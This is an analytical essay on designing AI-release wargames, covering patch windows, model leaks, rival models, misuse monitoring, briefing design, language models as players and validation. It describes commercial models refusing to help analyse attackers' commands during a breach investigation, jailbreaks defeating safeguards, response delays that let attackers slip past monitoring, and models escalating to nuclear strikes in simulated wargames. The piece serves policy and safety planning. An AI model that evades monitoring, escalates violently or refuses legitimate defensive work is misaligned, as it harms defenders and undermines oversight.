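Project Glasswing is the closest real case to the game's window. Under the game's rates, a defender with Mythos Preview takes about seven weeks to write, test and ship a patch after finding a flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the real average at two weeks for serious flaws. But of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimates it had reported to open-source projects by 22 May, only 75 had patches. If the two-week average covers only finished patches, it excludes the flaws that take longest to patch.

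Anthropic says people have become the bottleneck, because someone has to check each report, write to the maintainers, and design and distribute a patch. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. The game barely represents this bottleneck, because a better AI model also speeds up writing and testing patches, and the defender never has more than three flaws to deal with.

In the race, if Mythos Preview helps defenders find flaws faster than Opus 4.6 does, but write and test patches no faster, they would ship a patch after 11.8 rounds on average, and the attacker with Opus 4.6 would have an exploit after 11.7. The defender's average lead disappears, although a window still looks better for the defender than public release, under which the attacker needs only 7.1 rounds. Landolt and colleagues found that the rates for writing and testing patches affected defender welfare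 more than any others, so designers should check those rates first.

Repair speed also depends on who gets access. Companies using a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes much of this speed to the companies fixing their own code. Open-source repairs often wait for volunteers. An exercise in which players choose the trusted users needs at least two kinds of defender to capture this difference.

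### Leaks, rivals and safeguards

In the game, the attacker never gets the new model before the window ends. In reality, outsiders guessed Mythos Preview's web address and got in through a contractor's environment on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. On 23 April, Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the group still had access but had not used it for cyberattacks.

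If an attacker got the model on the first day, the race would go as it does under public release, but the company would still bear the drawbacks of the delay. Adjudicators could roll for a leak each week. A 3% weekly chance of a leak gives a 12-week window a 69% chance of staying secure and a 24-week window only 48%. The best window would probably be shorter than in the original game. A leak to a few curious people does much less harm than one to a criminal market, so a second roll should decide who gets the model.

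Attackers may not need a leak if another company offers a similar model. The Decoder reports that AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months. A 168-day window lasts about five and a half months, so an open-weight equivalent could arrive before it ends. Closed rivals can catch up sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 beat Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting flaws less than three months after Mythos Preview appeared, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

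A rival may match only some of Mythos Preview's abilities. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that open-weight models were getting good at finding flaws but were nowhere near Mythos Preview at writing exploits. In the game, an attacker who finds flaws at Mythos Preview's rate but writes exploits at Opus 4.6's rate needs 10.4 rounds instead of 11.7. An attacker with the opposite combination needs only 8.4. Players deciding when to end a window should therefore know which ability a rival has matched.

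Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes rivals and other substitutes directly. In Commey's model, a window of t years gives defenders a head start if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. The probability is:

P(head start) = d / (d + s) × (1 − e^(−(d + s)t))

Here d is the yearly rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, and s is the yearly rate at which sophisticated attackers get a substitute. Commey's illustrative values are 2.5 and 0.95, which correspond to average times of about five months and just over a year. With these values, a 168-day window succeeds 58% of the time. Extending the window to a full year raises this to 70%, whereas doubling d while keeping the window at 168 days raises it to 79%. If defenders are slow (d = 0.5) and attackers quick (s = 4), even a year-long window succeeds only 11%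 of the time. Players who can pay to help defenders install patches may therefore have a better option than a longer window.

Landolt and colleagues' game also leaves out safeguards. Under public release, the attacker gets the new model's full abilities, which is closer to publishing its weights than to releasing Fable 5 with classifiers. If safeguards kept the attacker's rates halfway between those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the attacker would need 8.8 rounds for an exploit instead of 7.1, and public release would look better.

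Commey compares four policies: permanent controlled access, a window followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, the window was best in 31%, and open weights with safeguards in 44%. These shares are not probabilities, and they changed a lot when Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions. The contrast with the 80% to 95% still shows how much the choice of causes and options matters, because Landolt and colleagues did not compare the window with a safeguarded release.

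### What the authors say about their simplifications

In the game, the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. Landolt and colleagues reply that this makes the defender too strong under every policy, so the benefit of a window must come from the difference in AI models. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that the result comes from the defender's extra information, but it leaves open how large the benefit would be for a defender who couldn't see the attacker. If there were two flaws, such a defender might spend weeks patching the one nobody was attacking.

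The attacker also cares only about damage and pays nothing to attack. Landolt and colleagues say the game therefore gives an upper limit on harm, since a real attacker has expenses and would attack less. This is useful for planning defences, but it can distort a decision about delay. If the game overstates the harm that a window prevents but not the losses from waiting, the recommended windows will be too long.

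The evidence for the paper's numbers is weak, but the paper argues that the ability rates affect only how much a window protects, not whether it does. It says public data can't establish the delay cost, so it reports the best window for a range of costs. It also describes the conversion from rounds to days as approximate and says the game identifies a strategy, not a precise duration. Organisers should therefore avoid telling players that research supports a 168-day window.

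The paper leaves safeguards, different kinds of defender, repeated releases and competition between companies to future work. The same goes for the company's own interest, since it weighs its private cost of delay against defenders' welfare and may choose a shorter window than would be best for society.

### Adding monitoring

Monitoring would give players another option, in which the company releases the model publicly and watches for attackers. To include it, adjudicators need three numbers: the chance of detecting an attacker in a given week, the share of innocent users who trigger an alarm, and the time between an alarm and the loss of access.

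The table applies the first and last of these to an attacker with Mythos Preview and shows how often the attacker finishes an exploit before losing access. The detection rates are invented.

| Weekly chance of detection | Company cuts access at once | Company takes two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 64% |
| 30% | 16% | 32% |

At the higher detection rate, taking two weeks to respond doubles the attacker's chance of success. Players could improve the outcome by hiring more investigators or building a better detector, but an exercise that models monitoring only as on or off would hide that choice.

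False alarms slow the response. Suppose a million people use the model, 100 of them are attackers, and the company detects 30% of attackers each week. If one innocent user in a thousand also triggers an alarm each week, the company will flag about 1,000 innocent people and 30 attackers in the first week. A team that can review 500 accounts a week will fall further behind every week. If the company instead cuts off everyone it flags, it will lose customers, including some defenders.

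Strict safeguards have already hindered a defender. When Hugging Face investigated its breach, commercial AI models refused to analyse the attackers' commands because the material looked dangerous. According to Commey, the team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran itself. A release exercise could give the defender's team the same problem during an attack.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to estimate whether a company can respond in time. They ask testers to get harmful help from a protected model and record how long it takes. Bans count as extra time, because a banned user has to get a new account. They add the testers' times to the time an attacker would need with an unprotected model. If a project takes ten weeks without safeguards and getting round them takes another five, an attacker has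 the same chance of success after fifteen weeks as after ten weeks without safeguards, and some attackers will give up before then.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the company's limit because attackers need time to use the model's help, so the company stays below the limit if it fixes the problem or restricts access within one month. They call the one-month figure an arbitrary stand-in and say the argument fails for attacks that cause harm quickly. A company guarding against an attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy would have to respond within hours, and a game with seven-day rounds can't show whether it did.

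A developer can't see how people use published weights, so the detection rate for an open-weight model is zero, and the players can't raise it later. Commey points out that removable safeguards can still discourage casual users. Open weights also make monitoring other models less valuable, because an attacker who loses access to Fable 5 can continue with the best open model. Adjudicators can give that attacker the open model's rates instead of removing the attacker from the game.

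### Using a model during a session

Organisers of a two-hour exercise won't have time to build and solve a game like this during play. They can calculate the outcomes of the listed options beforehand and give the facilitator a table, with the assumptions behind each number on the back. If players do something unexpected, an expert can change the relevant assumption and write down why. For example, if players pay for a team to help hospitals install updates, the expert could double the installation rate and leave the attacker's abilities unchanged.

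The organisers should also tell players the odds behind the result. If a group chooses a defender-only window, the attacker will still finish no later than the defender about half the time by the simple calculation above, even though the window gives better odds than either alternative. A group that saw this happen without knowing the odds would probably conclude that it had chosen badly.

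## Briefing the players: how detail changes their decisions

Two groups of players with the same model, options and odds can still decide differently if their briefings use different wording. Whoever writes a briefing must choose whether to name real companies, how much background to give, whether to list the options, whether to set the players a goal, and how certain to sound about the model. Researchers have tested several of these choices, but mostly in surveys and nuclear wargames, so their results are only a rough guide for release exercises.

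### Three survey experiments

Brutger and colleagues reran three well-known survey experiments and varied the detail in each. They chose experiments with simple designs and large effects, which made it easier to see whether detail strengthened or weakened an effect.

| Experiment | Respondents | What the original varied | What Brutger and colleagues added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite Cues | 4,039 | Whether a politician from the respondent's own party, one from the other party, or nobody endorsed an immigration policy | A famous endorser (Donald Trump or Joe Biden), a little-known senator, or the invented "Stephen Smith" |
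| In-Group Favoritism | 4,491 | How many jobs the United States and a trading partner would gain or lose from a deal | No extra background, filler, or "charged" background that bears on the deal |
| Nuclear Weapons | 4,462 | Whether conventional missiles had a 45% or 90% chance of destroying an Al Qaeda nuclear laboratory, when nuclear missiles had 90% | A long or short news story, set in Syria, Bolivia, the invented "Malaguay" or an unnamed country |

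All the original effects reappeared. People were more likely to oppose an immigration policy if a politician from the other party backed it, to support a trade deal if their own country gained more, and to prefer a nuclear strike if it was more likely to work.

In each experiment, some respondents were also told explicitly that the situation was hypothetical, and this made no detectable difference to any of the effects. Organisers of a release exercise therefore have little reason to pass off an invented jailbreak report as a real one.

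*Abstraction in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to a wider range of survey experiments and found much the same pattern.

### Real or invented names

The laboratory's location made no detectable difference to the Nuclear Weapons results. In Elite Cues, an endorsement from Trump or Biden had a stronger effect than one from Stephen Smith, but an endorsement from a little-known senator did not. People were no better at remembering the famous endorsers, so Brutger and colleagues think Trump's and Biden's names mattered because people already had strong opinions about them.

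If a briefing says that the UK AI Security Institute has warned against a release, players' opinions of the institute will probably affect how they react to the warning. That suits an exercise about whether officials trust the institute. If the exercise is about the warning itself, "a government testing body" is a safer description.

Brutger and colleagues also advise choosing real actors who fit the story. Players who know Anthropic would find it odd if the company suddenly published Fable 5's weights, and might stop taking the scenario seriously. The experiments give this advice little support, since Bolivia fit the story poorly but worked as well as Syria. But people who follow AI for a living would notice an implausible company sooner than most survey respondents would notice an implausible country.

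A designer who wants to vary something about the company, such as whether its safety record is good or bad, needs to invent the company, because players already have a view of any real one.

Players may think of real countries or companies even when the briefing uses invented names. To discourage this, the designers of the nuclear game SIGNAL gave its three countries unfamiliar borders and coloured them purple, green and orange, avoiding red, according to Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*. After a release exercise, organisers can ask players which real company they had in mind and check whether those who thought of OpenAI decided differently from those who thought of Google.

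### How much background to give

Extra background weakened the effects that Brutger and colleagues were measuring. People who read the long news story about the laboratory responded less to the missiles' chance of success than people who read the short one. In the trade experiment, charged background significantly weakened the effect of the job figures, while filler did not. The result for both kinds of background together fell just short of significance (p < 0.08). The extra background did not reverse the effect in either experiment.

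People who got more background were also worse at remembering the fact being tested, such as which strike was more likely to succeed. Brutger and colleagues conclude that background weakens an effect by making people forget its cause. That is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. The charged background included a $47.5 billion trade deficit and companies that might struggle to compete, which gave people other reasons to like or dislike the deal even if they remembered the job figures perfectly.

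If players forget part of a briefing, a game could understate how much that information affects decisions. Suppose that learning about an equally capable rival model would change the decision of 30% of the players who remember it. If 90% of players remember, the briefing changes 27% of decisions. If a longer briefing lowers recall to 60%, only 18% of decisions change, and the organisers may wrongly conclude that rivals hardly matter.

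Forgetting is probably less of a problem in a group, because one player can remind the rest. If each of six players had an independent 60% chance of remembering the rival, the chance that at least one did would be 99.6%. That player still has to speak up, and a junior analyst may not contradict a minister who has just said that no rival exists. Organisers can make speaking up easier by printing the fact on a card that stays on the table.

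But a card on the table could also make the fact more prominent than it would be in real life. If a real official would find the rival on page nine of a long file, a one-page briefing will exaggerate the rival's influence on the decision. Brutger and colleagues recommend a short text to test whether a fact has any effect, and a fuller one to measure how much it matters alongside other information.

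Expert groups also differ from the survey respondents, who came from online panels and had no special knowledge of nuclear weapons or trade. A security official who reads "Critical in cybersecurity" may know the definition and fill in details that the briefing left out. Experts can also question the facilitator, and they may have to defend their choice to colleagues. These differences could make extra background more or less distracting for experts, and the surveys can't show which.

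Better equipment is another way to add detail. *Going Digital* describes a board game for trying out ideas for new technology, and a later digital version that moved some pieces automatically. Turns became quicker, but players did not find the game more useful, and the researchers saw no improvement in the amount or quality of information players provided. The researchers had not yet measured the players' discussions closely, and the digital version changed how the game ran more than what it represented. Still, the result is a reason to try a release exercise on paper before paying for a dashboard of simulated cyberattacks.

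### One question as a survey and as a wargame

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used a survey and SIGNAL to investigate the same question of whether countries are more likely to use nuclear weapons if they have "tailored" ones, such as warheads with a low explosive yield.

In SIGNAL, three players compete online over five rounds to build infrastructure, gather resources and hold territory. Two of them have nuclear weapons. In 209 games those two had only high-yield weapons, and in 216 they also had tailored ones. The regression results imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games in both conditions.

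Survey respondents read about similar situations and advised a national leader on a rival's military base, a cyberattack of unknown origin and a nuclear threat. In the survey, tailored weapons made respondents significantly more likely to recommend nuclear use.

In the game, the odds of nuclear use were 2% higher with tailored weapons (95% confidence interval: about a third lower to 57% higher). This estimate is too imprecise to show that playing the game made people more careful than answering the survey did. The effects in the survey and the game may have been similar in size.

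The game and the survey also differed in more than their level of detail, since SIGNAL's players were trying to win against human opponents who could retaliate. Survey respondents with tailored weapons could recommend any of three kinds of nuclear strike, while those without could recommend only the high-yield kind, so the longer list alone might have increased nuclear use. Goldblum told Popular Science that the mismatch should caution other researchers, because the choice of method can influence how people behave.

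Players' confusion may also have made the game's result less clear. A reviewer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Video game review* (2019) found it hard to tell what was happening or why other players had different options, and said this interfered with strategic signalling. Goldblum admits the game is hard to learn and says some of its complexity is there for realism. Players who don't understand the weapons can't respond sensibly to a change in them, so complicated rules, like a long briefing, can hide an effect.

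SIGNAL's players also knew which round was the last, when they could strike without fear of retaliation. When that round is excluded from the count, the share of games with nuclear use falls to about 61% without tailored weapons and 66% with them, though the difference is still not significant. Players in a release exercise might likewise publish a model's weights in the last turn because they won't have to deal with the consequences. Organisers can avoid this by not announcing which turn is the last.

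Researchers also disagreed about who should play. Researchers at RAND argued that understanding international conflict requires experts, so data from members of the public are of little use. Reddie replied that this might be right but that RAND had no data to support it. Reddie and Goldblum found that games with more players from national security jobs were about as likely to involve nuclear use as other games, but each additional such player raised the odds of a high-yield strike by about 40%. That result was statistically significant, but they tested many characteristics and outcomes, so it could be a coincidence.

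### When a game hides the victims

One possible reason players use nuclear weapons so often in SIGNAL is that the game doesn't show anyone dying. A high-yield weapon destroys six hexagons on a map. The hypothesis that abstract games encourage escalation by hiding the harm to people comes from John Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of wargaming at RAND in the 1950s.

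*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites Emery as finding that early US attempts to replace human players with computer models led to more "rational" play but also more nuclear use. The assumed explanation is that computers lack moral values and empathy. Applying this explanation to human players, who do have empathy, means also assuming that they feel less of it for points on a scoreboard than for people in a story.

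Neither SIGNAL nor the Nuclear Weapons surveys test that assumption. SIGNAL's players may have used nuclear weapons simply to win. In Brutger and colleagues' wording of the surveys, the long and short stories both said that either kind of strike would kill about 1,000 civilians. A proper test would keep the number of deaths the same and vary how vividly the briefing described them.

In a release exercise, adjudicators might report an attack as "a loss of four points" or as "two hospitals cancelled operations for a week". If Emery's hypothesis holds, players who read about the hospitals will be more cautious about releasing the model. But withholding the model also harms people, such as patients at a hospital whose supplier could have used it to find a security flaw before attackers exploited it. A briefing that describes only the victims of attacks will probably push players towards restricting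 the model, so the writer should describe both kinds of harm in equally vivid detail or give numbers for both.

### Menus and stated goals

Adding an option to a list can change what players choose, even if they would never pick that option. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes another look better. For example, a general release with classifiers may look like the boldest choice on a menu, but may look like a moderate compromise if the menu also includes "publish the weights with no safeguards".

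The number of similar options also affects players' choices. If undecided players chose at random from a menu with one kind of general release and one kind of trusted access, half would choose trusted access. Three-quarters would if the designer split trusted access into three versions. Real players don't choose at random, but some in a two-hour session will be unsure, and the menu will influence them most.

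Organisers can avoid much of this by asking players to describe their decision in their own words before showing them a list of options. Organisers can then ask the group to pick the closest option, which makes answers easier to compare. If a group changes its decision after seeing the list, organisers learn that the list affects what players choose.

The evidence on stated goals comes mostly from games that AI models played. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) had models play two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. At first the models set their own goals and avoided war. They avoided it again when Red got new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

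League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't be sure what caused the change. The result is still a useful warning, because a goal can seem like harmless background to the person writing it. A sentence like "You run a company that must stay ahead of its rivals" could affect a release decision more than a page about the model would.

Giving players cautious goals doesn't necessarily make them more cautious. Lamparth and colleagues designed a game in which advisers to the US president respond to a crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Players received three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels in 17 more games per 100 with these priorities than without them. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it chose each of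 two orders to hold fire in 24 fewer games per 100. The models may have given more weight to protecting the ships and crews than to avoiding escalation, which came last.

Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect of removing the priorities on the models but not on human players, who might react differently. A release exercise could test this on people by telling some groups that the company's priorities are, in order, public safety, revenue and good relations with the government, and letting the other groups decide what the company wants. If real executives would have such a list from their board, the exercise should normally include it.

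### How sure the briefing sounds

Wargamers disagree about what players do when they are unsure about a technology. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players to examine whether uncertainty leads countries to strike first or hold back, and whether certainty leads them to escalate by attacking their enemy's weapons more aggressively.

Similarly, players who can't tell how dangerous an AI model is might withhold it as a precaution, as OpenAI did with parts of Astra's release, or they might release it because nobody has proved that it is dangerous. A team that feels certain its safeguards work might release the model more widely than an uncertain team would.

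The closest evidence on how players respond to facts about an AI system comes from the carrier game. Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that a new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither fact made a statistically significant difference to human teams' decisions, though there were signs that accuracy might matter. With only 21 human teams spread across four versions of the briefing, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

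Every team knew whether the weapon was accurate, so the game tested how players responded to good or bad news about it, not how they responded to uncertainty. To test uncertainty in a release exercise, the designer could give every group the same best estimate and vary only the range around it. One group might learn that attackers get past the safeguards in about 10% of attempts, and another that the figure is about 10% but could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. If the second group chose a slower release than the first, uncertainty would be the likely reason.

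### Language models as players

Officials are harder to book than language models, so organisers may want to fill some or all of the seats with AI. Lamparth and colleagues compared how 107 national security experts played with how teams of similar backgrounds, simulated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, played. Each model played 80 games for the comparison.

The game had 21 possible actions. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose 13 of them. For GPT-4, they found no significant difference on eight. They summarise this as agreement on about half the actions, but more human teams might have revealed more differences.

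The simulated discussions were much less like human ones. The imaginary advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the models to make them argue. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the results. A release exercise depends on the security official and the chief executive wanting different things, so models that behaved like this would be poor substitutes for people.

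Those models date from 2023, and current ones may be better at playing a role, but the choice of model still matters. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with three newer models. Google's Gemini 2.5 chose an average of 0.90 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Meta's Llama 3.1 chose 3.47, so the results of an organiser who used only one of these models would depend heavily on which one they used.

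Researchers also disagree about why models escalate. In an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suggest that the models learned from texts on nuclear strategy, which are full of threats and say much less about backing down. League and Dawson suspect that the design of the games was responsible. Their own players had no set goals at first and could make any move, while Payne's chose from a menu. They don't know which difference mattered, and propose running one model a few hundred times to find out.

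A few hundred runs could answer that question because it is about the model. They could not show what officials would do, however many runs there were. The error in such an estimate has two parts:

average squared error = bias² + (variance of one run ÷ number of runs)

Extra runs reduce only the second part. Suppose half of all official groups would choose trusted access, but the model chooses it 70% of the time. After 1,000 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 67% to 73%, but the estimate would be 20 percentage points too high, and more runs would not correct this. League and Dawson compare the problem to weighing a steak repeatedly while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. Ten randomly chosen official groups would give a much less precise estimate, but its typical error would be about 16 points, slightly smaller than the model's.

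Using several models shows how much they disagree, but averaging their answers removes only the biases that point in different directions. If Panda and Reddie are right about the training texts, most models will share a bias towards escalation. Models may also share a bias about AI releases, since they were trained on much of the same public argument about those releases. A company's model might be biased about that company.

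A model's bias cancels out when comparing two briefings only if it is the same under both. If a model chose trusted access 20 points too often with either a short or a long briefing, the difference between the two results would still be right. But a model may also react to the added detail differently from people. In the carrier game, the weapon's accuracy significantly affected the decisions of both GPT models, while its effect on the human teams was not significant. A designer who tested that briefing only on models would have concluded that accuracy was an important detail, without knowing whether it mattered to people.

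Models can also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that has read about Fable 5 might similarly have the government suspend access and restore it 18 days later, even if the scenario gives officials no reason to do either.

Models are more useful for preparing an exercise. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to look for contradictions in a scenario, predict what players will ask, and draft the answers. In a release exercise, a designer could give the briefing to several models and ask each to explain what the AI system can do. If the explanations differ, the briefing is probably ambiguous.

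An AI model can also take the role of an AI in the exercise. Panda and Reddie say that games between models provide information about models, not people. League and Dawson largely agree, but point out that people and AI may make future decisions together. If a company's executives would ask their own AI for advice before a launch, the exercise could give the human players an AI adviser and record when they follow its advice.

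### An experiment with tiers and profiles

None of the AI exercises described so far gave matched groups different descriptions of the same model to see whether their decisions changed. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run.

All groups would decide how to release one invented model. Half would receive its capability tier and the other half its profile.

| | Tier briefing | Profile briefing |
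|---|---|---|
| Abilities | "Critical in cybersecurity", with the developer's definition | Usually finds unknown flaws in well-protected systems; nearly always takes over a small network once inside; chance of getting in from outside unknown |
| Cost of an attempt | Not given | $100 to $300 |
| Safeguards | Not given | The public version refuses 85% to 95% of harmful requests |
| Nearest rival | Not given | Four to seven months behind |
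| Padding | Facts about the company's offices and history | None |

The padding makes the two briefings equally long, so differences in reading time don't explain the result. It is a reasonable choice because filler did not significantly weaken the effects in the trade experiment. Everything else would be the same for both halves, including roles, goals and time allowed. Before the experiment, independent specialists should confirm that the profile meets the developer's definition of Critical, because otherwise the two halves would be deciding about different models.

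The organisers would assign groups at random, after making sure each half had a similar mix of officials, company staff and security specialists. They should also ask about players' attitudes to AI beforehand. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* reports that people who favour punitive domestic policies, such as the death penalty, tend to be more willing to use nuclear weapons. General attitudes to risk or regulation might influence release decisions in the same way, and one half could by chance have more cautious players.

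After reading the briefing, each player would privately choose a release policy and estimate the chance that criminals would cause serious damage with the model within a year. The group would then discuss the decision, write it down in its own words, and pick the closest option from a list. The private answers would show the briefing's effect, and the group's answer would show whether discussion strengthened or weakened it. A short quiz at the end would check what players remembered.

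Players with the tier briefing will probably ask for the missing facts. If the facilitator supplies them, the experiment will compare two profiles. The facilitator should therefore say that the testers have not provided that information, and write down every question, because the questions show which facts players thought they needed.

The spread of decisions matters as much as the average. If the tier groups split between public release and withholding while most profile groups chose trusted access, the tier groups had probably imagined different models. Their private estimates of damage would help confirm this. If both halves were equally divided but gave similar estimates, the disagreement would more likely be about how much risk to accept, which a more detailed profile wouldn't settle. If nearly every group in both halves chose trusted access, the tier would be enough for this decision.

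Organisers could start with an online version for individuals, which is cheap and would expose unclear wording. They would still need the group version, because players in a discussion influence one another. For the same reason, 120 people in 20 groups provide only 20 independent group decisions, which might be enough to detect only a large effect.

The experiment's results would also apply to only one model and one decision. With a less alarming profile, the profile groups might choose a wider release than the tier groups instead of a narrower one. The experiment could show that a profile changes players' decisions, but not that it improves them, because nobody knows the right release policy for an invented model.

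## Checking whether simulated outcomes track real differences in risk

In an exercise on an AI release, players may ignore a difference that matters, such as whether the model can break into a hardened network by itself. Even if they respond sensibly, the adjudicators may announce harm that bears little relation to the real danger. For example, if 80% of groups restrict the more dangerous of two models and 50% restrict the safer one, the players are noticing the difference. But if the adjudicators roll dice at the same odds for both models, attacks with either will succeed equally often.

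The table lists ways of checking for these faults, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What it needs | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | A few specialists for a few days | Missing facts, impossible moves, false statements about the model | Whether players will behave as the experts expect |
| Sensitivity analysis | The adjudication rules and some saved decisions | Which assumptions the result depends on | Whether those assumptions are true |
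| Comparison across levels of detail | A coarse and a detailed version of the same case | Whether simplifying changes the best option | Which version is right, or an error they share |
| Known-difference test | Dozens of sessions for players, none for adjudicators | Whether outcomes respond to danger and not to trivia | Whether the response is the right size |
| Comparison with past releases | Records of several similar releases | Whether the exercise could have produced what happened | What another decision would have led to |
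| Comparison with later deployment data | A written forecast and months of waiting | How far off the forecast was | Harm that nobody detected or that the decision prevented |

### Expert review and sensitivity analysis

Reviewers should have no stake in the launch. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the report of a working group of experienced wargamers, recommends an independent board with the power to question everything from the scenario's data to the final analysis. Merle Robinson, a member of the working group, guessed that checklists and peer review would add about 20% to the time or cost of developing a game.

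The group was especially worried about games that look valid but lead to bad decisions. It borrowed three warning signs from research on scientific fraud: people think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody in their field expects exact repetition. A company that runs a wargame about its own launch could show all three. The group advised organisers to have the sponsor play the enemy, and to keep the sponsor off the home team and out of adjudication. In a release exercise, an executive who wants to launch the model would therefore play the criminals. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) similarly argues that whoever commissions a policy simulation that uses language models should not control its validation.

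Even independent reviewers may share the beliefs of their field. John Hanley, another member of the working group, suggests asking separate teams to model the same situation. If their answers differ substantially, the result depends on who built the model, but agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake.

Once the adjudication rules are written, designers can change the assumptions and see whether the result changes. A common method is to vary one number at a time around a best guess. In *Experiments in Multiresolution Modeling (MRM)*, a RAND study of military models, Davis and Bigelow (1998) argue that many policy problems are too uncertain for any best guess to be meaningful. They prefer to vary all the uncertain inputs together and look for a policy that does well across the whole range.

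For a release exercise, the inputs might be how fast defenders repair flaws, how soon a rival appears, how often attackers get past the safeguards, and how likely the model is to leak. Three values for each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Ten inputs would give 59,049, which a computer can run but a person would struggle to interpret. A coarse model is therefore easier to search thoroughly.

Extra inputs can also add error, depending on how the model combines them. If a model multiplies its inputs, as the formula for expected yearly harm does, errors accumulate. Ten factors that are each off by about 10% make the product off by about 32%. If a model adds 5,000 independent items of similar size, each off by about 10%, most of the errors cancel and the total is off by only about 0.14%. Hanley's rule of thumb is too simple because it ignores this difference. It estimates a model's error as the typical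 error of one input times the square root of the number of inputs, so with 5,000 inputs that are each off by about 10%, the answer would be right only to within a factor of about seven.

Designers can test adjudicators by asking them to rule again on decisions that players have already made. Epstein did this with an exercise that had four published findings. One finding was based on only 15 rulings, and the event behind it occurred at a different rate with most of the AI adjudicators and in every repeat run. Epstein's panel of judges also recorded how much its members disagreed, but their disagreement did not predict which rulings were fragile. Organisers should therefore publish the number of rulings behind each conclusion.

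### Comparing coarse and detailed versions

Multiresolution modelling means describing the same thing at different levels of detail, either in one model or in a family of linked models. A release exercise might have a one-page table of expected harm for each capability tier and a long simulation that follows every attack step by step.

According to Davis and Bigelow, these two versions don't have to agree about everything. They have to give roughly the same answer to the question their users are asking, such as which option is best:

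P(A(F(x))) ≈ P(f(A(x)))

Here x is the detailed starting situation, F is the detailed model and f is the coarse one. A turns details into summary figures, and P picks out the result that matters for the decision. On the left, the analyst runs the detailed model and then summarises, while on the right the analyst summarises first and then runs the coarse model.

Suppose the detailed simulation gives average losses of 11 for public release, 5 for trusted access and 6.5 for withholding, while the table gives 8, 6 and 7. Both rank trusted access first and public release last, so they support the same choice of policy, but they differ on how much money to set aside for damage after a public release.

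Davis and Zeigler, in *Multi-resolution Modeling and Integrated Families of Models*, write that a single run of the detailed model needn't match the coarse one, because the coarse model may describe an average over many cases. They also write that a coarse model may work only under certain conditions, as a simple fluid model can hold for smooth flow and fail for turbulence. Similarly, a harm table for each tier might work while everyone uses the AI model through the company's own service, and fail once somebody publishes the weights.

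Davis and Bigelow argue that detailed models are not inherently closer to the truth, so designers can't assume the detailed version is right when the versions disagree. Bigelow once tried to estimate the US Air Force's budget for repairable aircraft parts by adding up the results of a model that managed each part separately. The model worked for about 99% of parts and staff dealt with the exceptions by hand, but the total was still completely wrong.

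The Air Force usually fixed a problem with an exceptional part by buying more of it, so the exceptions drove the budget. It also had to set the budget two or three years before the parts arrived, and many other parts became exceptions in that time. If a random 1% of parts ran into trouble each month, for instance, about 26% would do so at least once in 30 months.

Adding up software repairs could go wrong in the same way. A total based on Project Glasswing's two-week average could miss the many reported but still unpatched flaws, which give attackers the most time.

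Detailed models also tend to leave out how the people in charge would respond. A real commander who is losing a battle will usually retreat, but units in a combat simulation may follow their script and fight to the end. A step-by-step simulation of an attack on a hospital might let the attacker work for 15 hours because nobody programmed the staff to disconnect the network. Multiplying the simulated harm by the number of hospitals would greatly exaggerate the national harm.

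Sometimes a simple model fits observations better than a detailed one. Davis and Bigelow describe researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory whose very detailed simulation of traffic in Albuquerque gave miserable results. When the researchers started again with a few simple rules for how cars speed up and slow down, they could readily match observed traffic patterns.

Davis and Bigelow recommend using evidence from each level of detail to correct the models at the others. For example, analysts can use red-team tests to estimate the odds in a coarse table, and national figures on past attacks to check whether a detailed simulation lets far too many attacks succeed.

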